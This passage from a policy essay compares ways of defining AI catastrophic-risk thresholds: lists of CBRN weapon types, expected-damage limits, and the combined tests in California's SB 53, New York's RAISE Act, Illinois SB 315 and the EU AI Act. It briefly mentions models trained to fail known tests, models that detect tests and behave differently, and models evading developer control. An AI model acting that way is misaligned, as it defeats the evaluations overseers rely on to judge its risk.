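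People would probably behave differently under a rule than under a standard. Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. This timing matters a great deal for weapons, because a developer may not learn that it should have withheld a model until it is in court over an attack whose damage no company could pay for. By contrast, a driver who learns in court what "reasonable care" meant can drive better next time, and an insurer can usually compensate whoever was hurt.

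Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they like if they accept the extra work. Critics often call rules blunt, and a list that lumps a skin irritant together with sarin is blunt, but that is because its drafters kept it simple.

### Less room to argue

A developer that stands to earn billions from a release is a poor judge of whether the release is too dangerous, and each additional estimate it has to make gives it another chance to reach an answer that favors release.

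Suppose the threshold is 50 expected deaths a year, and a developer is assessing the risk of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Its experts estimate that its model raises the yearly probability of the attack by between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. That means between 1 and 100 expected deaths, so the developer could honestly claim to be above or below the threshold. This range is invented, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range when a regulator wants a clear line.

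A team that has spent a year building a model will be inclined to find it safe, and a wide range of estimates makes it easy to reach that conclusion wrongly, even without dishonesty. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) compares rules and standards without assuming that people respond to law rationally.

With a list, the company no longer estimates how many people an attack would kill. But it can still argue that its model gives too little help to matter, or comply with the list only on paper, for instance by training the model to fail the tasks that testers are known to use. *From Principles to Rules* warns about this sort of box-ticking. Testers can make it harder by keeping their tasks secret and replacing them often.

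### Existing agencies and existing treaties

Governments already employ experts on the listed weapons. *Legal Considerations* makes the general point that agencies can build deeper expertise in a narrow field than a legislature can. In the United States, the health and agriculture departments already judge which biological agents are most dangerous. Much of the information needed to test a model's nuclear knowledge is classified, so a developer could not write that test alone. No agency has comparable experience with "events that kill more than 50 people" as a single category.

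Legal authority is a weaker argument for listing weapon types than expertise is. The statutes that let officials inspect a laboratory's freezers were not written with language models in mind, and courts have become less willing to let agencies stretch their powers. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a 2010 Department of Energy decision that a "small electric motor" in an energy efficiency law could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The department won because courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court today would choose the reading it found better.

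An agency that tried to regulate AI models under an old law about pathogens would have a much weaker legal basis than the Department of Energy had. Congress could solve this by explicitly telling an agency to define the dangerous capabilities and update the definition. A statute could then name the weapon types, which change slowly, and leave the tests to regulation. Public notice and comment on the regulations can still take from several months to several years, though agencies can sometimes shorten the process in an emergency.

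The treaties could also make international agreement easier. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, recommends showing diplomats that states have already made relevant commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention is an encouraging example, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War. Two governments that distrust each other's estimates of AI risk might still agree that no model should help terrorists make anthrax weapons.

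But the agreement covers less than the abbreviation CBRN suggests. Nearly every state has renounced chemical and biological weapons, but no treaty bans radiological weapons as a class, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts five states as nuclear powers. There is even less agreement beyond weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has the support of more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Yet the campaign does not prescribe a definitive list of prohibitions, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. It offers examples, such as mass surveillance and help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats.

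### Weapons that are intolerable in kind

Besides these practical arguments for a list, there is the moral argument that some weapons are so abhorrent that nobody should have to calculate how much damage they would do before forbidding them.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, moral limits that hold whatever the consequences. In its account, the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks are categorically intolerable and should be prohibited rather than managed. A single landmine usually kills or maims one person, so the size of the explosion cannot be why most countries banned them, although campaigners also pointed to the thousands of civilians whom mines hurt every year.

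If this is right, a threshold can be defined without estimating deaths. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent crosses the threshold even if the person most likely to be harmed is the one making it.

Some categorical language rests on an argument about damage. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) calls certain AI capabilities "globally unacceptable" because they pose large-scale, irreversible harm to society. Anyone who accepts this reason should be willing to take a weapon off the list on learning that it could only ever hurt a few people, whereas someone who believes in absolute constraints should keep it listed.

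The moral argument is also harder to apply to models than to weapons. The treaties forbid people to make certain things, whereas a model that gives advice changes the chance that somebody else succeeds in making them. Chemistry textbooks and search engines change that chance too. If every increase were intolerable, however small, textbooks would have to be banned, and almost nobody believes that. Some increase is therefore tolerable, and the absolutist has to decide how much, which is the sort of calculation the argument was meant to avoid. The moral argument removes the need to estimate how bad an attack would be, but someone still has to estimate how much the model helps.

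Jackson and colleagues do not rely on the categorical argument themselves. They think phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right area of concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently, and they want methods that turn such phrases into probabilities.

### Applying a list to a frontier model

Suppose a regulator has accepted the case for a list and must choose one to assess a new model. The treaty definition of a biological weapon is too broad for this purpose, so the regulator uses only the top tier of the American select agent list.

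The regulator then breaks an attack into stages and looks for those where ignorance is what stops people. A model can supply knowledge, but it can't supply money, materials or steady hands. Imagine that an attack has three stages, and that a novice without the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting through planning, a 10 per cent chance of getting through production and a 50 per cent chance of getting through delivery. The chance of getting through all three is

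0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5 per cent.

Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at planning, 10 per cent at production and 50 per cent across the remaining steps, which gives a 4.5 per cent chance of completing them all. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this total only to 5 per cent, while one that raised the chance at production to 50 per cent would raise it to 22.5 per cent. Testers should therefore concentrate on production, provided that the obstacle there is a lack of knowledge and not of manual skill.

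The multiplication works only if each figure is the chance of passing a stage among people who passed the earlier ones. Jackson and colleagues criticize most current risk models for treating their parameters as independent, which they think is rarely justified. A novice who completed production with step-by-step help from an AI model may be less able to manage delivery than someone who completed it without help.

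Proxy tasks, such as finding out why a routine experiment with a harmless microbe failed, are much easier to write for one class of pathogen than for "mass casualties". This is an advantage of naming weapon types in a threshold. At a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues, 22 experts broadly agreed that benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test tasks, need to fit specific risk scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues also treat benchmarks as better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely or harmful its use would be. This is a bigger problem for thresholds based on expected damage than for lists of weapon types, because a regulator with a list mainly needs to know whether the capability exists. But the other concerns raised at the workshop apply to any test. Developers may game it or report its results selectively, models may detect it and behave differently, and once most models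 get nearly full marks, it no longer distinguishes between them.

To turn the results into a decision, the regulator needs a pass mark. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points. Of 50 novices who try the task with only the internet, 10 succeed. Of another 50 who also have the model, 20 succeed. The measured uplift is 20 points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, it would still run from roughly 14 to 26.

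Raman and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin to thresholds to allow for this kind of uncertainty. The regulator could act at 10 points instead of 20, which would catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones. However, it cannot use the list of agents to establish that 20 was the right number.

Finally, the regulator attaches a control. For example, the developer must filter the dangerous answers and secure the weights against theft before releasing the model. *Legal Considerations* points out that a model's capabilities generally cannot be measured until after training. A list can therefore delay a release, but the dangerous model already exists by the time anyone tests it, and somebody could steal it.

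### What the list leaves open

The regulator in this example had to decide for itself who the novices were and how much help was too much. The best-known texts would not have given it much guidance:

| Text | Weapons | Who gets the help | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | CBRN weapons | "Non-experts" | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" |
| IDAIS statement | Weapons of mass destruction | "Actors" | "Substantially" |
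| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Chemical and biological weapons | Non-state actors | "Meaningfully" |
| Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 | CBRN weapons | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly" |

"Non-experts" includes both a schoolchild and a physicist who has never studied biology, and a model might greatly help the physicist without helping the schoolchild at all. None of the texts quantifies the help required. The executive order counted a model as dangerous even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse, a point the other texts might have left open to dispute.

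A threshold based on damage has the same gaps, so the gaps are not a reason to prefer it. They do weaken the claim that developers can tell from a list whether their models meet the threshold.

### Tiers

A more serious objection is that a list treats trivial and catastrophic uses alike. A threshold defined only as "chemical weapon" could cover both Carol Anne Bond's act of putting chemicals on a doorknob and a nerve agent attack on a crowded underground train.

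The obvious reply is to divide the list into tiers, as governments did with the chemical schedules and the select agents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) considers risk tiers a key element of risk management for frontier AI, and examines how safeguards should match them. A drafter might put agents that could start a pandemic in the top tier, weapons that could kill many people in one place in the middle tier, and common chemicals that could injure a few people in the bottom tier. A model that could help with top-tier weapons would not be released. One that could help with the middle tier would need filters and better security, and one that could help only with the bottom tier would need nothing beyond its ordinary refusals.

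Whoever sorts the weapons can hardly avoid considering how much damage they could cause, so the reply concedes something to the other side. But specialists can make that judgment once for each weapon instead of once for every model, and on Kaplow's analysis, avoiding repeated work of this kind makes a rule worthwhile. They also need much less precision than an expected-harm threshold would require, since they can rank a pandemic above a minor burn without knowing how many people it would kill.

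## The case for defining thresholds by expected damage

Sorting weapons into tiers requires judging how much damage each one could do. Supporters of harm-based thresholds want developers and regulators to make that judgment openly, with numbers where possible, for every dangerous capability, including those that don't involve weapons.

Older industries already use something like expected damage to set limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries usually assess risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, while AI developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues give examples of the limits that other industries use. Under American aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In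 the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Both limits apply whatever goes wrong, including failures that no regulator thought to list.

### Why start from damage

Koessler and colleagues mainly argue that people want thresholds in order to avoid harm, so a threshold stated in terms of harm addresses what they care about. A capability is only a proxy for harm, and drafters can pick the wrong one. They may restrict a skill that turns out to be harmless, or overlook one that kills people.

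This argument can justify looser controls as well as tighter ones. When companies wrote their first capability thresholds, they seem to have considered mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues think this can make thresholds too strict, because would-be attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have since improved its defences.

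Measuring expected damage also lets a company compare different dangers in a common unit. Suppose it can spend $10 million on filters that would prevent two expected deaths a year from chemical attacks, or on monitoring that would prevent forty from cyberattacks. A list that names both dangers gives the company no reason to prefer the monitoring. As Koessler and colleagues concede, the estimates alone would show that monitoring is the better choice, but a threshold adds a commitment to act on them.

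Defining thresholds by expected damage also fixes the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows how the new model will score. Otherwise a company can test the model first and then decide that the risk it found is acceptable. Even with a fixed limit, a company can still deliberately underestimate the risk to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody can control the final estimate.

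A limit on damage also lets the developer choose its safeguards, and it may find cheaper or better ones than a regulator would have prescribed. This flexibility makes more work for the regulator, which has to examine each company's reasoning and may have to produce its own estimates.

The last argument, from Raman and colleagues, is that thresholds should count small harms that add up, as well as single catastrophes. Their paper covers CBRN weapons and seven other categories of risk, including cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, discrimination and economic disruption. The first draft, in November 2024, dealt only with capabilities that malicious people could exploit. They widened it after consultations and new policy proposals persuaded them that the most likely harm would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in important areas of life.

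No weapons treaty would cover most of this, but it isn't clear that a damage threshold would either. Their definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and it is hard to see what unit a regulator would use to measure that. The case for damage thresholds is strongest for harms that people already know how to measure.

### Three definitions that disagree

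Even for deaths, which are easy to count, "harm-based" can mean at least three things. A drafter can set a minimum level of damage for a single event, as California did, or limit expected harm over a year. A drafter can also use severity only to decide which capabilities to track, and define the thresholds some other way.

These can give quite different answers. Suppose that three models each have one dangerous capability (all the numbers here are invented):

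- Capability A adds a 20 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people.
- Capability B adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills a million.
- Capability C adds 1,000 attacks a year that kill five people each.

Suppose also that the damage floor is more than 50 deaths in one event, that the limit on expected harm is 100 deaths a year, and that the selection test is whether a single event could kill more than 10,000 people.

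| Capability | Expected deaths a year | Damage floor | Expected harm | Selection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | Crosses | Does not cross | Not selected |
| B | 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 | Crosses | Crosses | Selected |
| C | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 | Does not cross | Crosses | Not selected |

Only B counts as dangerous under all three definitions. C is expected to kill more than 400 times as many people as A, yet the damage floor covers A but not C, because no single attack is large enough. The floor also treats A and B alike, although B's expected toll is about 80 times higher. Because the floor doesn't include a probability, it needs further wording to exclude events that are possible but extremely unlikely.

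A careful estimate of expected harm should already include how society would respond to early attacks. This answers a possible defense of the floor, that society can respond to a thousand small attacks after the first few but gets no second chance with a million deaths. Karnofsky makes a similar point about fraud. If AI made fraud much easier, early incidents would probably lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became enormous. Including such a response can lower the estimate without changing the ranking. If the police could stop the attacks in C after the first hundred, the expected toll would fall from 5,000 deaths to 500, which is still more than A's.

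A drafter who thinks that one huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total can also build that into the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is

10⁻⁵ / N².

That allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of ten deaths, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of a hundred, and a 1 in a billion chance of a thousand. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. If we similarly score the three capabilities by multiplying probability by the *square* of the deaths, A scores 720, B a billion and C 25,000. B now ranks far above C, but C still ranks above A.

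Companies have mostly used severity to select which risks to cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines OpenAI's policy, which describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy attaches no probability to those figures, and the paper scores it zero on whether it states the risk OpenAI will tolerate as a quantified severity and probability. The policy's thresholds refer to capabilities that "significantly increase" existing risks, so the figures are little help to a tester deciding whether a model has crossed one.

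### From a damage figure to a capability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but because risk estimates are unreliable, they would mainly use them to help set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI's capabilities could lead to harm. They use it to look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit, and that level becomes the trigger for stronger safeguards.

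Suppose the limit for one kind of attack is two expected deaths a year. A serious attempt happens about once a decade, and a successful one would kill 200 people. A model that made every attempt succeed, when all would otherwise have failed, would add 20 expected deaths a year, so a model can raise the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points before it reaches the limit. A regulator with only a list of weapons would have no argument for choosing 10 points, or 20. The 10-point figure follows from the limit, but it is no more reliable than the guesses about how often people will try and how many would die.

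Koessler and colleagues would still let a company depart from the result. If the estimates suggest that a capability threshold is too loose, the company might keep it anyway because the capability is very beneficial, or because it has good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it returns to companies much of the discretion that risk thresholds were supposed to remove. (The paper discloses that one author's spouse holds equity in a frontier AI company.)

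Karnofsky used damage earlier, to choose which capabilities should have a threshold. When he published his proposal in December 2024, he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

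His underlying test for safeguards is whether they reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying or restricting useful applications of the model. He calls this a high bar, and he used the figures of $100 billion and $10 billion to find threats that might clear it. He didn't put percentages on "nontrivial" or "substantial", but if a nontrivial chance of losing $100 billion means 1 per cent and a substantial chance of losing $10 billion means 10 per cent, the expected loss is $1 billion in both cases.

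He and his collaborators made rough estimates of the damage with and without strong safeguards, and he ended up with six capabilities:

| Capability | What Karnofsky offers on damage |
|---|---|
| Helping a non-expert produce and release a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, by comparison with COVID-19 |
| Helping a state programme develop more advanced weapons of these kinds | Possibly much more than a natural pandemic |
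| Raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the best | Hard to estimate |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities much faster | Possibly tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Hard to quantify |
| Automating AI research | Speculative, but potentially extreme |

The damage criterion led Karnofsky to two capabilities, persuasion and AI research, that no list of weapons would include. But he relied on little arithmetic, since he gives no dollar figure for either of them or for state cyber operations. His comparison to a pandemic also doesn't support including chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person. He supports including one cyber capability by citing a 2017 attack that cost an estimated $10 billion, but he acknowledges that the case for the cyber capabilities is probably weaker and that judgment calls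 will inevitably play a large part. His figures are useful as a reminder to look for very large harms, but much less useful for ruling capabilities out.

Both approaches require someone to work out how much closer a model brings a given actor to causing the harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), CSIS intern Carter Musheno describes a gate, the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor reaches the gate by climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials and whatever else the job takes. A model can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply centrifuges, so it might bring a state laboratory up to the gate and leave a novice near the bottom of the ladder.

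An estimate of damage depends heavily on the steps that remain between a model's help and actual harm. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for work with viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants had to do the physical laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it. Under a capability threshold about written protocols, the first result might be decisive. Someone estimating deaths would have to give more weight to the second, though newer models could change that result.

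But the height of a gate shows only how hard it is to reach, and CSIS says explicitly that it doesn't show how bad the outcome would be. That outcome could be a single poisoning or a pandemic. To set a damage threshold using the gates, a drafter would also have to estimate how many people are near each one, how many of them want to go through it, and what would happen if they did.

### What the text must settle

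A limit such as "100 expected deaths a year" is incomplete, because two competent people could apply it to the same model and disagree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

A damage threshold needs a unit. A limit in deaths would not cover a cyberattack that bankrupts thousands of businesses and kills nobody. A limit in dollars would, but it gives more protection to places with expensive property. Raman and colleagues point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poorer one. They also think people may accept different levels of risk depending on whether the rule counts lives lost or quality of life. A rule that uses both deaths and dollars needs an exchange rate between them. At $10 million a life, roughly the order of magnitude that American regulators use, Karnofsky's $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths.

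The text must also specify which harms count toward the same limit. If ten types of attack each have their own limit of 100 expected deaths, a model can add nearly 1,000 expected deaths without crossing any of them. American regulators dealt with this problem for rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues recount that the regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the overall level about the same.

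A threshold defined by expected damage needs a time span. The aviation industry measures risk per flight hour, and the nuclear industry measures it per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop. A twelve-month span would exclude an attack three years after a model's release. The problem is worse if the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't take them back and people may keep using the model for years after the assessment period ends.

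A threshold based on expected damage needs a rule for which harms to attribute to the model. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, but this test covers far too much when applied to a general-purpose model, since a model that millions of people use will contribute in some small way to all sorts of accidents and crimes. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only direct effects, which would include attacks by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, treat job losses that leave large groups of people destitute as an intolerable outcome. Two drafters could therefore agree to define danger by damage and still disagree about whether mass unemployment should count.

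For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that a model causes, measured as a difference rather than a ratio. A baseline that changes as other companies release models is even easier to exploit if it includes models they haven't released yet. Each company can then argue that its own release would add almost nothing, and all of them release their models. To prevent this, the definition of a threshold has to state that expected releases by other companies don't lower a model's estimated damage.

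Suppose a model would lead to 100 extra deaths a year from attacks but help medical researchers prevent 1,000. It would reach a limit of 100 deaths a year if only harms count, but not if benefits count too, because it would save 900 lives a year overall.

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and think no benefit could justify them, but they would let regulators weigh benefits against lesser risks. Koessler and colleagues distinguish setting a limit from applying it. Regulators in other industries often disregard benefits once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level, but Koessler and colleagues think benefits should always count when setting that level. A more useful technology can then have a looser limit.

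This second view seems better. If benefits played no part in setting the limit, there would be little reason to tolerate any deaths, and nobody would be allowed to build an airport. But if companies could bring up benefits again at each release, they would have a strong incentive to overstate the cures their model might discover. Setting the limit once, with the benefits in mind, and then holding companies to it avoids most of this problem.

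The benefits are still hard to value. The maritime industry borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

### Putting a price on lives

Many people will find it distasteful to define thresholds by expected damage. An official who sets a limit of 100 expected deaths a year has to decide that 99 are acceptable, and someone has to say what a life is worth in order to compare deaths with the cost of safeguards.

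Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model. In their example, a company's model adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If such a weapon would kill 100,000 people, the company has accepted ten expected deaths. People who draft a list of weapons also accept some deaths when they leave cyberattacks off it, and more when they decide that only "significant" help counts.

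This is a good reply to the claim that lists avoid the problem, but it doesn't show that people will agree on a number once they have to choose one. Regulators in other industries haven't agreed on one. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold range. Some of that range reflects differences between activities, such as moving dangerous goods and building tunnels, but regulators seem to have copied many of their limits from one another and seldom worked them out from costs and benefits.

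A company might also treat a published threshold as permission to impose any risk below it. If it has promised to stay below 100 expected deaths, it may see no reason to spend money on getting from 90 to 10, even if it could do so cheaply. Several industries deal with this by setting two limits. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. That phrase is vague, as critics say, but the rule still prevents a company from stopping at 90 expected deaths merely because 90 is below 100.

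Koessler and colleagues think that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, and better incentives, because a developer collects the revenue from a release while most of the people who might die in an attack have no say in the decision. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Until a government sets them, companies are choosing the thresholds themselves, usually without stating the number.

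## The case for combining a list with a damage test

A threshold that names "chemical weapons" can cover an injury as minor as the burned thumb in Carol Anne Bond's case, and a limit on expected deaths depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. Many lawmakers have responded by using both kinds of test. In the most common version, a risk counts only if it involves a listed kind of event that would cause enough damage. The damage floor excludes trivial cases like Bond's. Because of the list, developers do not have to consider every way a general-purpose model might contribute to a disaster, such as by giving bad advice to an engineer designing a bridge.

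### California's definition, clause by clause

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for most of what followed. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

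- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute does not specify how probable the harm must be. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes disasters that nobody could have predicted, and "material" excludes risks too small to matter, but the statute defines neither word and sets no time period. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people. A developer could reasonably call that risk immaterial because it is so unlikely, or material because it amounts to 100 expected deaths a year.

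The model doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm, only to contribute materially to it. Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the floor of more than 50. An attack that breaks 51 people's legs therefore qualifies, but one that kills exactly 50 people and seriously injures nobody else qualifies only if it also destroys more than $1 billion in property. Any numerical floor produces some oddities like this.

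"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen money or erased data may count towards the $1 billion. The wages and sales a city loses during a week without electricity are harder to count as "damage to, or loss of, property", even if they far exceed $1 billion.

A model can meet the CBRN route just by advising a human, but to meet the cyberattack route it has to act without meaningful human supervision. The list therefore doesn't cover an attack in which a criminal gang uses a model to find a weakness in a power company's network, write the code and plan the attack, if people direct each step.

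Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The most important covers information that anyone can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a large general-purpose model. A developer can therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot provides it. It is debatable whether the exclusion applies when a model combines public facts from fifty papers into a usable plan that was not itself public. The other two exclusions cover lawful activity by the federal government, and harm caused by the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

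California's statute omits some parts of a complete threshold. It doesn't specify who receives the expert-level assistance or prescribe a particular safeguard once a model poses a catastrophic risk. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their own capability thresholds and what mitigations they apply. The statute therefore defines catastrophic risk but leaves companies to set the capability thresholds, so a company with a loose threshold can comply by publishing it and keeping to it.

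The statute also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Nobody has a duty to review whether 50 people, $1 billion or the three routes are still the right choices.

### Two more states, almost the same words

The early version of New York's RAISE Act set a different threshold. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, it covered events that would kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, through a CBRN weapon or certain conduct by an AI model. The harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, hardly any pandemic risk would qualify.

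Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the threshold of more than 50 people and the phrase "foreseeable and material".

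Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definition. From 2028, the act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. These audits should expose a company that ignores its own thresholds, but are less likely to catch one that sets them too high, because the act doesn't specify how high they may be.

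Because New York and Illinois copied California's definition, developers can assess a model once and use the result in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states. The disadvantage is that any mistake in California's definition is now in the other two states' laws as well.

### "And", "or" and "such as"

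How a drafter joins the two tests can matter as much as the numbers. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must meet the damage floor and involve at least one of the three routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law instead lists the floor and the routes as four alternatives. Under that reading, any expert-level help with a chemical weapon would be a catastrophic risk, even if the weapon could hurt only one person.

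SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, listed specific harms but also allowed for unlisted ones. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Its definition of "critical harm" covered CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by lightly supervised models if these cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It did not define mass casualties. A final clause added other grave harms "of comparable severity", so a disaster that nobody had thought to list could still count if it was bad enough. The UN commission of 1948 had similarly added future weapons comparable to those it listed.

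SB 1047 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A vague final clause is more worrying for a developer when it could block a release. Newsom's main objection, however, was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53 has neither the ban nor the final clause.

Executive Order 14110 combined the two tests even more loosely. Its main definition covered models that performed well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, "such as by" making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. These were examples, so another danger could qualify if it was serious enough, though the order gave no number for "serious". *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that this concern about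 effects led to a trigger based on computing power.

The European Union's AI Act starts from a very broad test of effects. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Elsewhere, the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This brings the EU closer in form to an expected-harm test than any American state, but the Act sets no threshold for probability or severity.

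A developer could hardly test a model against "society as a whole", so the EU's Code of Practice names four risks. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists them as CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. None of the American states lists manipulation. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show compliance, but those that sign it must always assess these four risks and also look for others that meet the Act's definition. As in California, each developer then sets its own tiers of risk, defined mainly by what its models can do.

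| Text | Status in December 2026 | Listed dangers | Damage test | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Enacted; the amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 | CBRN assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A risk must meet both |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by lightly supervised models | "Mass casualties" or, except for CBRN weapons, $500 million | Both, or another harm of comparable severity |
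| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | "A serious risk" | The list gives examples |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | "Significant impact" | The list is a minimum |

Gupta and Reddie would abandon both computing power and the list. They propose to define AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to create a decisive advantage in conflict, or to materially facilitate such effects. This definition covers a terrorist who intentionally misuses an ordinary system, as well as a system capable of designing a new pathogen, whatever its developer meant it for. The American planning definition of 1996 also accepts either intent or capability.

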